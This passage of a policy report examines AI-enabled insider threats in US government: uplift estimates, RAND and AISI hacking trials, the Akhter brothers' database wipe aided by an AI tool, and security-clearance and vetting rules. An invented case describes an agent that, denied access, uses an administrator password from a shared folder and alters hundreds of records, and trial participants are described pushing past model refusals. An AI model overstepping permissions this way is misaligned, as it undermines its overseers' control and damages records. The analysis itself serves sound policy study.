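To bring the expected number back to 1 by vetting alone, the government would have to identify and remove five out of every six motivated people who currently get through, cutting the motivated share to one in 600,000. It could also reach 1 by cutting the number of users to about 167,000, or by using access controls and monitoring to bring the able share back down to 10%.

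The result depends heavily on what share of motivated people could do damage before they had a model, and past cases cannot establish this. The table varies only that share, keeping the network the same and the share who can do damage with a model at 60%.

| Able before the model | Damaging insiders before | Damaging insiders after | Increase | Motivated share needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
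| 1% | 0.1 | 6 | 60-fold | 1 in 6,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 6-fold | 1 in 600,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 1.2-fold | 1 in 120,000 |

If half of motivated insiders could already do serious damage, a model could at most double the number who can. Judging by past cases, the share who were already capable was probably high for document theft and may have been low for sabotage. It therefore makes more sense to apply the formula separately to each kind of harm than to look for one figure for all insiders.

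The formula also leaves out how much damage each person could do. An expert who could cause one disaster alone and three with a model counts once in both cases. The example also assumes that a model changes ability but not motive, which may be wrong. Maimon and colleagues criticise Parker for listing goals such as money and revenge as if they explained crime, when people can pursue most of them lawfully. They draw on criminological theories in which temperament, grievances and immediate circumstances determine whether someone acts, and people weigh the likely reward against the effort and risk. On that view, some employees who would never have bothered with a difficult and risky act might be tempted by an easy one, and both shares in the formula would rise together.

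### Trials of hacking by novices

Uplift is the increase in what a person can accomplish with a model over what they could do without it. The idea that novices gain the most goes back to workplace studies from 2023, in which less experienced call-centre staff and weaker writers improved more than their colleagues. This may not hold for hacking, since a model that helps a novice answer customers a little faster may still leave them far from able to break into a server.

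The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the best trial on the subject from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people of different skill levels and gave half of them access to AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants worked through three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the best available when the trial began.

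Access to AI made little difference. Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed weren't statistically significant either.

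Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. This is a problem for any calculation that treats ability and motive separately, because an employee with a vague grievance who gets past the first obstacle in ten minutes may be more inclined to attempt the second.

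Refusals held some participants back. Half of those with AI access had a model decline to answer, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up requests. An insider might meet fewer refusals, because summarising reports and writing database commands are ordinary office tasks.

Participants in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running newer models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human overseer did little beyond dealing with stuck processes.

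The trial did not test novices, so strictly speaking it did not measure uplift. It also changed two things at once, replacing older models with newer ones and a chatbot with an agent, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. But once software can do the whole job from a plain request, the user's own knowledge hardly matters. Sperisen and colleagues describe the remaining barrier as the ability to install Claude Code. For a government insider, the height of that barrier depends on the employer. The official who complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil was, for the moment, closer to the participants with chatbots. If the department puts working agents on every desktop, it will remove the barrier for everyone.

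Other tests suggest that the change between the two RAND studies was part of a wider trend. UK AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without human help, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a pace that would make it nearly six times longer in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted.

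AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". That condition is an important limit for outsiders but not for insiders, who have access from their first day at work.

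The RAND challenges and AISI's simulated networks contain no defenders trying to catch the intruder, though getting caught is what insiders have most reason to fear. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations will need such defenders. An agent that solves a puzzle in an hour by trying many things in quick succession might be very easy to spot on a monitored network.

In a large hacking competition, however, experienced teams gained a good deal from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on the three-day, 36-challenge event, run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Hack The Box argues that beginners may lack the knowledge to check an agent's output and the skill to direct it. AI's advantage was greatest, at 3.89 times, on challenges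 of medium difficulty. Among the top 5% of teams the advantage was only 1.69 times, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

This deserves less weight than the RAND trial, even though it involved many more people. It was not a randomised comparison, so teams with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a company that sells training has an interest in finding that beginners still need it. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the difficulty a clerk would have judging whether a program was safe to run. But better agents need less direction, and the RAND retest involved almost none. The remaining evidence is thin. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, centres on a single undergraduate new to hacking exercises.

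None of these studies tested disloyal employees on a government network, so they can't supply a figure for the formula. They do show how much the estimate depends on when it is made. If the able share rose from 10% to 28%, matching the 18-point gain that novices made on RAND's easiest chain, the example network would have 2.8 damaging insiders instead of 1. The agents of spring 2026 solved every challenge RAND gave them, which would imply a much larger number for any harm that resembles those challenges.

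### Biology at the keyboard and at the bench

Researchers have studied novice uplift for longer in biology, because of fears that models could help people make weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The early results were mostly null. A randomised exercise with 15 teams in 2024 found no significant uplift, and OpenAI's trial that year with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild, statistically insignificant effect. A later trial found that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it.

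Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could work on entirely at a computer. Novices with access to several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with an AI model completed the core workflow, which was not significantly different from the rate in the group without one. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty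 range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a small disadvantage.

The studies measured different things. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells and tiny volumes of liquid, but doing it takes practice. When the task was to write a plan, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

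Most of what an insider does resembles the computer work more than the laboratory work, because searching files, reading reports and running commands all happen at a keyboard. The exceptions are getting material out of a guarded building and meeting a buyer, where models would help much less. The comparison is only an analogy, and a biology question with a right answer is easier to score than a theft, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from the laboratory result.

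### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, are a documented case of insiders using an AI tool in an attack on government data. They had misused insider access before. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* reports that Muneeb illegally accessed federal data held by an employer in 2013. The next year he took an IT job at the Department of Homeland Security, while Sohaib worked at the State Department through a contractor, and the two used their access to download sensitive information. Prosecutors said they also targeted passport and visa records. Both pleaded guilty in 2015 to hacking and fraud offences. A court sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

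By early 2025 they were working for another federal contractor, which Bloomberg identified as Opexus. The company provided software to more than 45 agencies and held data for some of them. On 1 February, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and the password was later used to get into that person's email, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

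The company then found out about Sohaib's conviction and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. The brothers immediately began to retaliate. They blocked other people from changing about 96 databases of government information, then deleted the databases over several hours. Many contained records of requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and some held sensitive investigative files.

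Prosecutors said in the US Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* that about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. The deletions went on for hours, so he may well have asked while they were still under way. In a later indictment, the department alleges that the brothers used an AI tool for help when they "did not know the database commands necessary" for what they wanted to do. It also alleges that they deleted event logs and later reinstalled the operating systems on their company laptops.

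The company's human resources staff had been recording the dismissal on Microsoft Teams, and the recording captured the brothers' conversation because they stayed in the meeting after everyone else had left. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime* quotes Sohaib asking, "Still connected? Still on the VPN?" The VPN let them reach the company's network from home. Sohaib then suggested deleting the databases, and Muneeb replied that the company could probably restore them from daily backups, but he was partly wrong. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all FOIA requests from 14 to 18 February, and that another lost a month of request records.

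Federal agents arrested the brothers in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison, and the court originally planned to sentence him on 9 September. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not list which brother it is for. No sentence for either appears to be public yet.

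The allegation about missing commands is the part of the case most relevant to uplift, because it describes a model filling a gap in an insider's skill while he was doing damage. The published account does not specify which commands the brothers lacked or whether they could have found them with a web search. People with their experience probably could have, so the tool may have saved them only minutes, though minutes can matter to someone whose access might end at any moment.

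The AI tool's help with concealment did the brothers little good. They deleted logs and wiped laptops, but the Teams recording survived, and prosecutors knew what Muneeb had asked the tool and when. The brothers' greatest advantage came from the company rather than from AI, because it dismissed two people with hacking convictions while at least one of them still had a working connection to its databases.

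## How clearance decisions are made, and what the criteria leave out

A background check should have kept the Akhter brothers away from government databases, because a court had already sentenced both to prison for hacking. Adjudication handles such cases well, since the evidence is in public records and concerns what the person has already done. Adjudicators have much less evidence when the concern is what someone might do with a new tool. Their criteria cover honesty, loyalty, debts and obedience to rules, but barely address how much damage a person could do.

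### From questionnaire to decision

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that the process starts with a conditional job offer and an agency willing to sponsor the applicant. The applicant then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire covering topics including relatives, foreign contacts, police records, drug use, debts and past use of computer systems. OPM, the government's personnel office, warns on the form that false answers can lead to dismissal or prosecution.

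An agency may grant an interim clearance after initial database checks. An investigator verifies the applicant's answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts more than 95% of background investigations. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph and a psychological examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* puts the average wait at 9 to 12 months.

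The file then goes to an adjudicator, who compares it with the thirteen guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually called Directive 4. The Director of National Intelligence issues them as Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy. Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For example, an unpaid debt may disqualify an applicant, but it counts for less if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant acted responsibly.

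The adjudicator does not simply add up the entries on the two lists. Directive 4 requires a judgement of the "whole person", which takes in favourable as well as unfavourable information. Nine factors guide it:

- how serious the conduct was;
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in;
- how often it happened and how recently;
- the person's age and maturity at the time;
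- whether they took part voluntarily;
- whether they have since changed;
- their motive;
- whether someone could use the conduct to put pressure on them;
- how likely it is to happen again.

A clearance decision is meant to be "an overall common sense judgment", but doubt counts against the applicant. The adjudicator may approve a clearance only if it is "clearly consistent" with national security interests, so a person can lose one on evidence too weak to convict them of a crime. The adjudicator can also approve a clearance with a warning or conditions such as extra monitoring. Before refusing a clearance, the agency may send a letter of interrogatory asking for more information, and then a statement of reasons setting out the allegations, according to the National Security Law Firm, which represents applicants.

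An automated system already makes decisions on the cleanest files and passes complex ones to specialists, according to DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the main investigating agency is also trying out AI for what an official called "little tiny decisions", which then go to a human. Directive 4 reserves eligibility determinations for "appropriately trained adjudicative personnel", which should limit how far agencies can take this automation.

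### The thirteen guidelines

PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, drafted the first government-wide version of the clearance guidelines, approved in 1997, and a 2006 update. The Director of National Intelligence signed the current version on 10 December 2016, according to ClearanceJobs (2017), and it took effect on 8 June 2017.

Nobody appears to have replaced or revised Directive 4 since it was signed. An official list of directives in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance* marks the polygraph directive as revised in 2020 but shows no revision to Directive 4. The guide by Walsh and colleagues, which is recent enough to refer to the Department of War, still names Directive 4 as the standard for clearances. Adjudicators in 2026 are therefore using criteria signed almost six years before the release of ChatGPT.

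The table lists the guidelines and how often each came up in contested cases. The figures are from *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions* (Miller, 2018), a draft study of 20,514 decisions by the Defense Department's hearings office between 1996 and 2016. These concerned industrial clearances, which contractors' staff hold. The decisions predate Directive 4, but the earlier guidelines covered much the same subjects.

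| | Guideline | Main concern | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or sedition | 0% |
| B | Foreign influence | Foreign ties that could divide loyalty or create pressure | 17.2% |
| C | Foreign preference | Acting for another country, or hiding a foreign passport | 8.0% |
| D | Sexual behaviour | Criminal or reckless conduct, or exposure to blackmail | 2.4% |
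| E | Personal conduct | Dishonesty, poor judgement or rule-breaking | 35.8% |
| F | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, gambling or unexplained wealth | 52.3% |
| G | Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement | 9.1% |
| H | Drug involvement | Illegal drugs or misuse of other substances | 10.8% |
| I | Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability | 0.3% |
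| J | Criminal conduct | Offences, whether or not prosecuted | 18.1% |
| K | Handling protected information | Mishandling classified or other sensitive material | 0.3% |
| L | Outside activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties | 0.3% |
| M | Use of information technology | Breaking the rules for computer systems | 0.3% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several guidelines.)

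Money and honesty dominate the list, while guidelines K and M, the two most relevant to AI, account for 59 and 52 cases in two decades. Another 141 cases carried a separate label, "security violations". The numbers are probably low partly because many of the people whose cases were decided were new applicants who had not yet had the chance to mishandle a secret. The hearings office had few decisions on computer misuse to draw on when people began using AI models at work.

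### Personal conduct, protected information and computers

Guideline E, on personal conduct, gives special weight to candour. A person who refuses to cooperate with an investigation, or to answer lawful questions truthfully, will "normally" be denied a clearance or lose it. Other disqualifying conditions include lying on the questionnaire, conduct that exposes someone to blackmail, and breaking a written commitment to an employer. Signed rules for using an AI system could be such a commitment if the employer made signing them a condition of the job.

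Two catch-all clauses make Guideline E broader than it looks. One lets adjudicators combine several concerns that would not be enough under any other guideline, and the other lets them consider credible adverse information that no other guideline covers. For example, an employee might spend weeks using prompts to try to get around an approved model's restrictions. That behaviour might not fit neatly under another guideline, but under Guideline E it could count as part of a pattern of rule violations or as a significant misuse of the employer's time.

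Guideline K covers the handling of protected information, which includes sensitive unclassified material and companies' proprietary information as well as classified documents. It therefore applies to users of GenAI.mil. Its nine disqualifying conditions include disclosing information to unauthorised people, storing it in the wrong place, and trying to see material outside one's need-to-know. Negligence can also be disqualifying. Four conditions can mitigate the concern: the passage of time, a good response to retraining, poor training or unclear instructions, and an inadvertent violation that the person promptly reported.

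Guideline M covers computer systems, and its definition includes software used to create, process or move information, which is broad enough to take in an AI model. The security concerns it lists include unauthorised entry, unauthorised changes to data, and using one system to break into another. One mitigating condition, which has no equivalent in Guideline K, is that the misuse was minor and "done solely in the interest of organizational efficiency and effectiveness".

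John Berry, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, wrote in ClearanceJobs in December 2025 that putting sensitive data into unauthorised AI systems was one of the most common Guideline M problems his firm saw. He added that failing to report a violation often does more harm than the violation itself, because concealment also raises concerns under Guideline E.

### Three invented cases

A logistics clerk with a deadline pastes part of a sensitive but unclassified supply report into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. Clause 40(d) of Guideline M, which covers transmitting protected information to an unauthorised system, fits this almost exactly, as does clause 34(c) of Guideline K, which covers handling it on unauthorised equipment. Whether the clerk also disclosed the report to "unauthorized persons" under 34(a) is less clear, because a chatbot is not a person but employees of the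 company that runs it may be able to read the conversation.

The clerk was trying to work faster, so the efficiency condition might mitigate the concern under Guideline M. It would not help under Guideline K, where the same act could still be a serious concern. The clerk meant to paste the text, so the act was not inadvertent in the ordinary sense, even if they did not realise that it broke a rule.

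The clerk has some grounds for claiming poor training, which can be a mitigating factor under both guidelines. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, reported on 7 December that the Defense Department was still creating some "very basic" required AI training, almost a year after it launched GenAI.mil. But the rule against sending protected information to unauthorised systems long predates AI, and a clerk who had taken ordinary security training would struggle to claim ignorance of it. The argument would be even weaker if the clerk could have used GenAI.mil, which the department has approved for this kind of information.

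An intelligence analyst might use an approved model on a classified network to ask about weapons programmes unrelated to the analyst's job. Clause 34(d) covers "inappropriate efforts to obtain or view" information outside one's need-to-know, so the question could count despite the approval, and even if the model refused to answer. But an analyst may need to ask a broad question to find out whether a programme is relevant, and the directive gives no test for telling this apart from an inappropriate effort.

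Clause 34(f) is harsher because it covers viewing information on a secure system beyond the person's need-to-know and does not mention intent. If the analyst asks a proper question about shipping and the answer includes a paragraph from a submarine file, the clause, read literally, applies as soon as that paragraph appears on the screen. The analyst could rely on the condition for inadvertent violations, but only by noticing the problem and reporting it promptly, which is hard if the answer does not identify its sources.

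An office manager builds an agent to update personnel records each night. When it lacks permission to open one database, it finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in and changes several hundred entries. Its actions match clauses 40(a), on unauthorised entry, 40(b), on unauthorised modification, and 40(c), on using one system to get into another. But these clauses do not specify who must commit the acts, since in 2016 the drafters could generally assume it would be a person.

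The whole-person factors help here, because an adjudicator must consider whether the manager took part knowingly and voluntarily. Someone who told the agent to finish the job by any means, or who saw the log and did nothing, is in a worse position than someone who reported it the next morning. Carelessness is harder to classify, because clause 40(g) covers negligence that persists "despite counseling by management", which excludes a first mistake, and 40(h) covers negligent misuse only if it damages national security. Neither clause could apply to a manager who carelessly gave an agent too much freedom but did no lasting damage.

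The Director of National Intelligence could clear up much of this by issuing guidance on how to apply the existing directive, as the office did for marijuana in 2021. Guidance on AI could explain when a question counts as an effort to obtain information and how closely a person must supervise an AI agent.

### Character and capability

All three cases concern following rules, and none of the clauses would help an adjudicator decide whether an applicant could do unusual damage with a model. The Security Executive Agent's directive bases eligibility on a person's "stability, trustworthiness, reliability, discretion, character, honesty, and judgment", and none of the nine whole-person factors concerns skill or the ability to do harm.

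Potential harm does affect how a position is designated. A "sensitive position" is one whose holder could have a "material adverse effect" on national security, even without access to classified information. *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, an official account of the current vetting reforms, confirms that the degree of vetting depends on the position's risk and sensitivity. People in more sensitive positions therefore face a deeper investigation, but adjudicators judge the results by the same thirteen guidelines.

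The argument for adding capability to the decision is that a sensible decision depends on the size of a possible loss as well as its probability. Suppose an applicant with gambling debts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying an employer, and the betrayal would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $1,000. If a model raised the damage to $60 million, the expected loss would be $6,000. An agency that valued this applicant at $3,000 more than the next candidate should hire the applicant in the first situation and not in the second, although the applicant is no more likely to betray anyone. (All these figures are invented, and no adjudicator could estimate a probability so precisely.)

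The usual argument for leaving capability out of the criteria is that it depends on the post and its permissions. If everyone on a network has the same model, the model does not help an adjudicator choose between two applicants. Taking it into account would only mean a stricter standard for everyone, and the agency would turn away many honest people with debts to exclude very few spies. Permissions can also change in an afternoon, whereas a clearance may follow someone from job to job for years. And if adjudicators counted personal skill as a risk, they would penalise the engineers and programmers the government is trying to recruit.

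This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that someone reassesses a post when its tools change. An agency that rated a clerk's job low-risk in 2024 may give the same clerk an AI agent in 2027 without reviewing that rating. Some ability also stays with the person, as it did with Schulte, who still knew how to restore his privileges after his managers had removed them.

Directive 4 offers a way to connect the two. When an adjudicator can resolve a concern only partly, the agency may grant eligibility with conditions, including "access restrictions" and extra monitoring. For example, it could let someone with unresolved debts read documents and use a chatbot but not build agents. Reliability programmes for nuclear posts go further and require closer vetting for particular functions.

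### How well the criteria predict betrayal

The directive says only that deliberate falsification "may be predictive" of a person's willingness or ability to protect national security. A proper test of the criteria would grant clearances to a random group of applicants, including some who failed them, and follow the group for decades, which no government is likely to do. People who are refused clearance never get the chance to show whether they would have been loyal, and known spies are so few that even a good criterion would be hard to validate.

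Miller's study covers many cases, about two thirds of which ended in denial. In a sample of 5,043 chosen to examine falsification, the study's statistical model implies that a person who had knowingly lied had about a 5% chance of getting a clearance. The chance was about 41% for people whom nobody had accused of lying, and 58% for those who had rebutted an accusation. This is strong evidence that judges punish dishonesty. But because the study doesn't measure who later betrayed a clearance, it provides no evidence either way on whether liars are worse at protecting secrets.

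The study's most relevant evidence comes from at least 420 people whose files described a harmful insider act, such as misuse, fraud or sabotage. Only two of these cases involved espionage, and both were industrial. Cases about mishandling information were slightly less likely than others to involve debts, and Miller suggested that easily identified problems such as debt might not be good signs of an insider threat.

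That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A case reached the hearings office only if the government had raised at least one concern. People accused of mishandling documents were included whether or not they had debts, while many others were included only because of debts. This selection would make the two problems look negatively correlated even if they were unrelated in the wider workforce, or if debt made mishandling somewhat more likely.

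Cases such as those of Montes and Laatsch show that the criteria miss people, but they don't show how many would-be spies the process turned away or deterred. The criteria address the right subjects, since money and divided loyalties were the most common main motives among the spies Herbig studied, but many loyal people also have debts or relatives abroad.

Agencies could try to offset the extra danger from AI models through vetting alone, by applying the guidelines more strictly, but nobody has the evidence to show that this would remove the right people.

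### Appeals, and conversations with a model as evidence

People who lose a clearance have some procedural rights under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. An agency must normally give them a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows, and a chance to reply. They may hire a lawyer at their own expense, request the documents behind the decision, appear in person before an official, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these procedures by certifying that it would reveal classified information.

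The details vary between agencies. *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in October that 2014 recommendations from Congress's auditors on revoking clearances were still open at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The source is a blog, though the claim is specific.

Courts offer little further help to people denied a clearance. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a labourer who lost his job at a submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of criminal convictions. The Supreme Court held that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. It called the decision a predictive judgement for the responsible agency to make, and wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance." Judges may still examine whether an agency followed its own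 procedures, and some constitutional claims can proceed.

An agency could probably use a cleared employee's conversations with a government model as evidence. Directive 4 allows adjudicators to consider "all available, reliable information" and makes no exception for chat records. Cleared employees have also signed an agreement acknowledging that the government monitors its networks. A prompt log, the stored record of what a user asked and what the model answered or did, should be more reliable than a colleague's memory of a conversation. But it may not prove who typed the prompts or why, since a question about stealing files could come from a thief or from someone writing a security course.

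A warning from software that scans these logs deserves less weight than the user's own words. The directive already bars an agency from acting against someone based on an examiner's technical reading of a polygraph chart unless the agency has other significant information. A similar sentence about automated suspicion scores would be easy to add.

Conversations with a commercial chatbot at home are harder for investigators to obtain. The government's separate directive on collecting social media posts covers only publicly available information, which excludes private chats. Investigators would generally need the person's consent or a legal order to get the record from the company. But they could also ask whether the person had ever put government information into a chatbot, and a person who refused to answer truthfully would normally lose the clearance under Guideline E.

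The least settled issue is how to treat what employees tell a model about their health. Directive 4 forbids any negative inference based solely on mental health counselling, but it also lists suicidal or paranoid behaviour as a possible concern, even without a diagnosis. It does not define counselling, so an employee who describes suicidal thoughts to an office chatbot may create a record without getting the partial protection that would apply if they told a therapist.

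## Checking cleared people between reviews

An adjudicator judges a person on the evidence available at the time, but the person may keep the clearance for decades, through divorces, debts and changes of mind. Continuous vetting is meant to catch those changes through automated record checks. It is good at finding arrests and unpaid debts, but it finds a grievance only if the grievance leaves a record. It also does not measure what people have learned to do with an AI model.

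### How a record becomes an alert

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for checking cleared people between reviews. Its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven kinds of record that software checks: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. The software alerts security officials when a record meets a preset criterion. People agree to the checks when they sign the clearance questionnaire. They can opt out, but their agency then cannot confirm that they remain eligible.

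An arrest is the simplest case. The FBI's Rap Back service notifies an agency when the bureau receives new criminal history on an enrolled employee. ClearanceJobs reported that at one point in 2024 the service covered about 602,000 people and had produced 2,232 alerts so far that year, 1,258 of them for arrests.

Nobody may take action based only on an alert. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the largest vetting service, first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide what to do using the same guidelines as for a new applicant. The adjudicators may leave the clearance alone, help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

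*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a security director at the contractor MANTECH complained that employees could not move to new posts while their alerts were unresolved. DCSA said it had trouble contacting some of the people who generated alerts.

### From periodic reviews to Trusted Workforce 2.0

The old system reinvestigated cleared people every five to ten years. In Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), DCSA's director described an employee with an arrest warrant for attempted murder, whom continuous vetting caught five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due.

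Automated checking took a long time to arrive. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) covers a Defense Department project whose history goes back to 1989. The government later adopted continuous evaluation, which kept periodic reinvestigations and added automated checks between them. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform begun in 2018, expanded this into continuous vetting, which adds information from the person's own agency and investigations prompted by particular events. Continuous vetting also largely replaces reviews at fixed intervals.

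The reform has three stages. The first checked criminal and terrorism records, and the second, called 1.5, added suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, according to a 2021 War Department article. People in national security posts are now at 1.5. They should reach the third stage, 2.0, in fiscal 2028, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform. That depends on a new computer system. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, told a House subcommittee that the Defense Department originally expected to finish the system in 2019. Overbaugh (2026), in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*, told the same hearing that earlier assurances about progress had been "too rosy". He also said the new system "will enable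 real-time continuous vetting", which implies that current checks are not fully real-time.

Enrolment has gone better, and by December 2024 DCSA had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*. For defence contractors, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations and required a new questionnaire every five years, whatever the person's clearance level. The guidance is dated 22 April, and DCSA (2026) announced it on 19 May. The questionnaire also helps the automated checks by keeping personal details current.

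The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), covering April to June, put enrolment in continuous vetting at 78% of the vetted workforce. Most of those not enrolled are outside national security posts. In "public trust" jobs, where misconduct would damage confidence in the government but not harm national security, enrolment was 54%, nine months after the deadline for enrolling everyone. Some of the people not enrolled may use AI models at work, since a GenAI.mil account does not require a clearance. The council rated its progress on managing risk "Poor", down from "Fair" two quarters earlier, because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

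The checks produce about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to an earlier Performance Accountability Council report. That is about 45,000 a quarter for four million people. DCSA estimates that it now finds problems three years sooner in high-risk posts and seven years sooner in moderate-risk ones. But the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026.

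Jamison found that the Department of Homeland Security had reported more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. The department rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk. At DCSA's rate of alerts per person, that many alerts would require about 44 million people, so the department is presumably counting every match, including trivial ones. GAO checked the continuous vetting data that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024 and found 86% of it inaccurate or incomplete. None of these figures measures how many leaks or acts of espionage the checks have prevented.

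### What the records miss

Money and divided loyalties were the two most common motives in Herbig's study, and the records are much better at revealing money trouble. Someone with gambling debts will often miss a payment, and the lender will report it. Divided loyalties can show up in travel records as an unexplained trip abroad, but Montes went to Cuba on a false passport. Laatsch's motive was political, and none of the seven categories covers political opinions. As of 2020, the checks did not include social media either.

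A recent grievance is even harder to detect. An employee who is denied a promotion may be furious within days without missing a payment, breaking a law or leaving the country. New skills are just as hard to detect, since a clerk can spend a month learning to build AI agents without any change to their credit report or criminal record. An alert about that training would be of little use anyway, because the Defense Department is encouraging its staff to learn to build agents.

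### The time between motive and harm

Continuous vetting can prevent harm only if someone responds to the alert before the insider acts. Suppose an employee defaults on a loan and decides the same day to sell secrets. The lender takes 30 days to report the default. The record then goes unnoticed until the next automated check, which is on average half the interval between checks away. Reviewing the alert takes another 13 days, the Homeland Security average.

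| Interval between checks | Average wait for a check | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 913 days | 956 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 58 days |
| One day | Half a day | 43.5 days |
| None (instant checks) | 0 days | 43 days |

(The 30-day reporting delay is invented, and officials would probably review a serious alert faster than average.)

If the employee needs 90 days to choose the documents, work out how to remove them and find a buyer, monthly checks leave security staff about a month to intervene. If a model cuts the preparation to ten days, even instant checks come 33 days too late. Replacing five-yearly checks with more frequent ones was a big improvement, but going from daily to instant checks would save only half a day. The rest of the delay comes from lenders, courts and reviewers.

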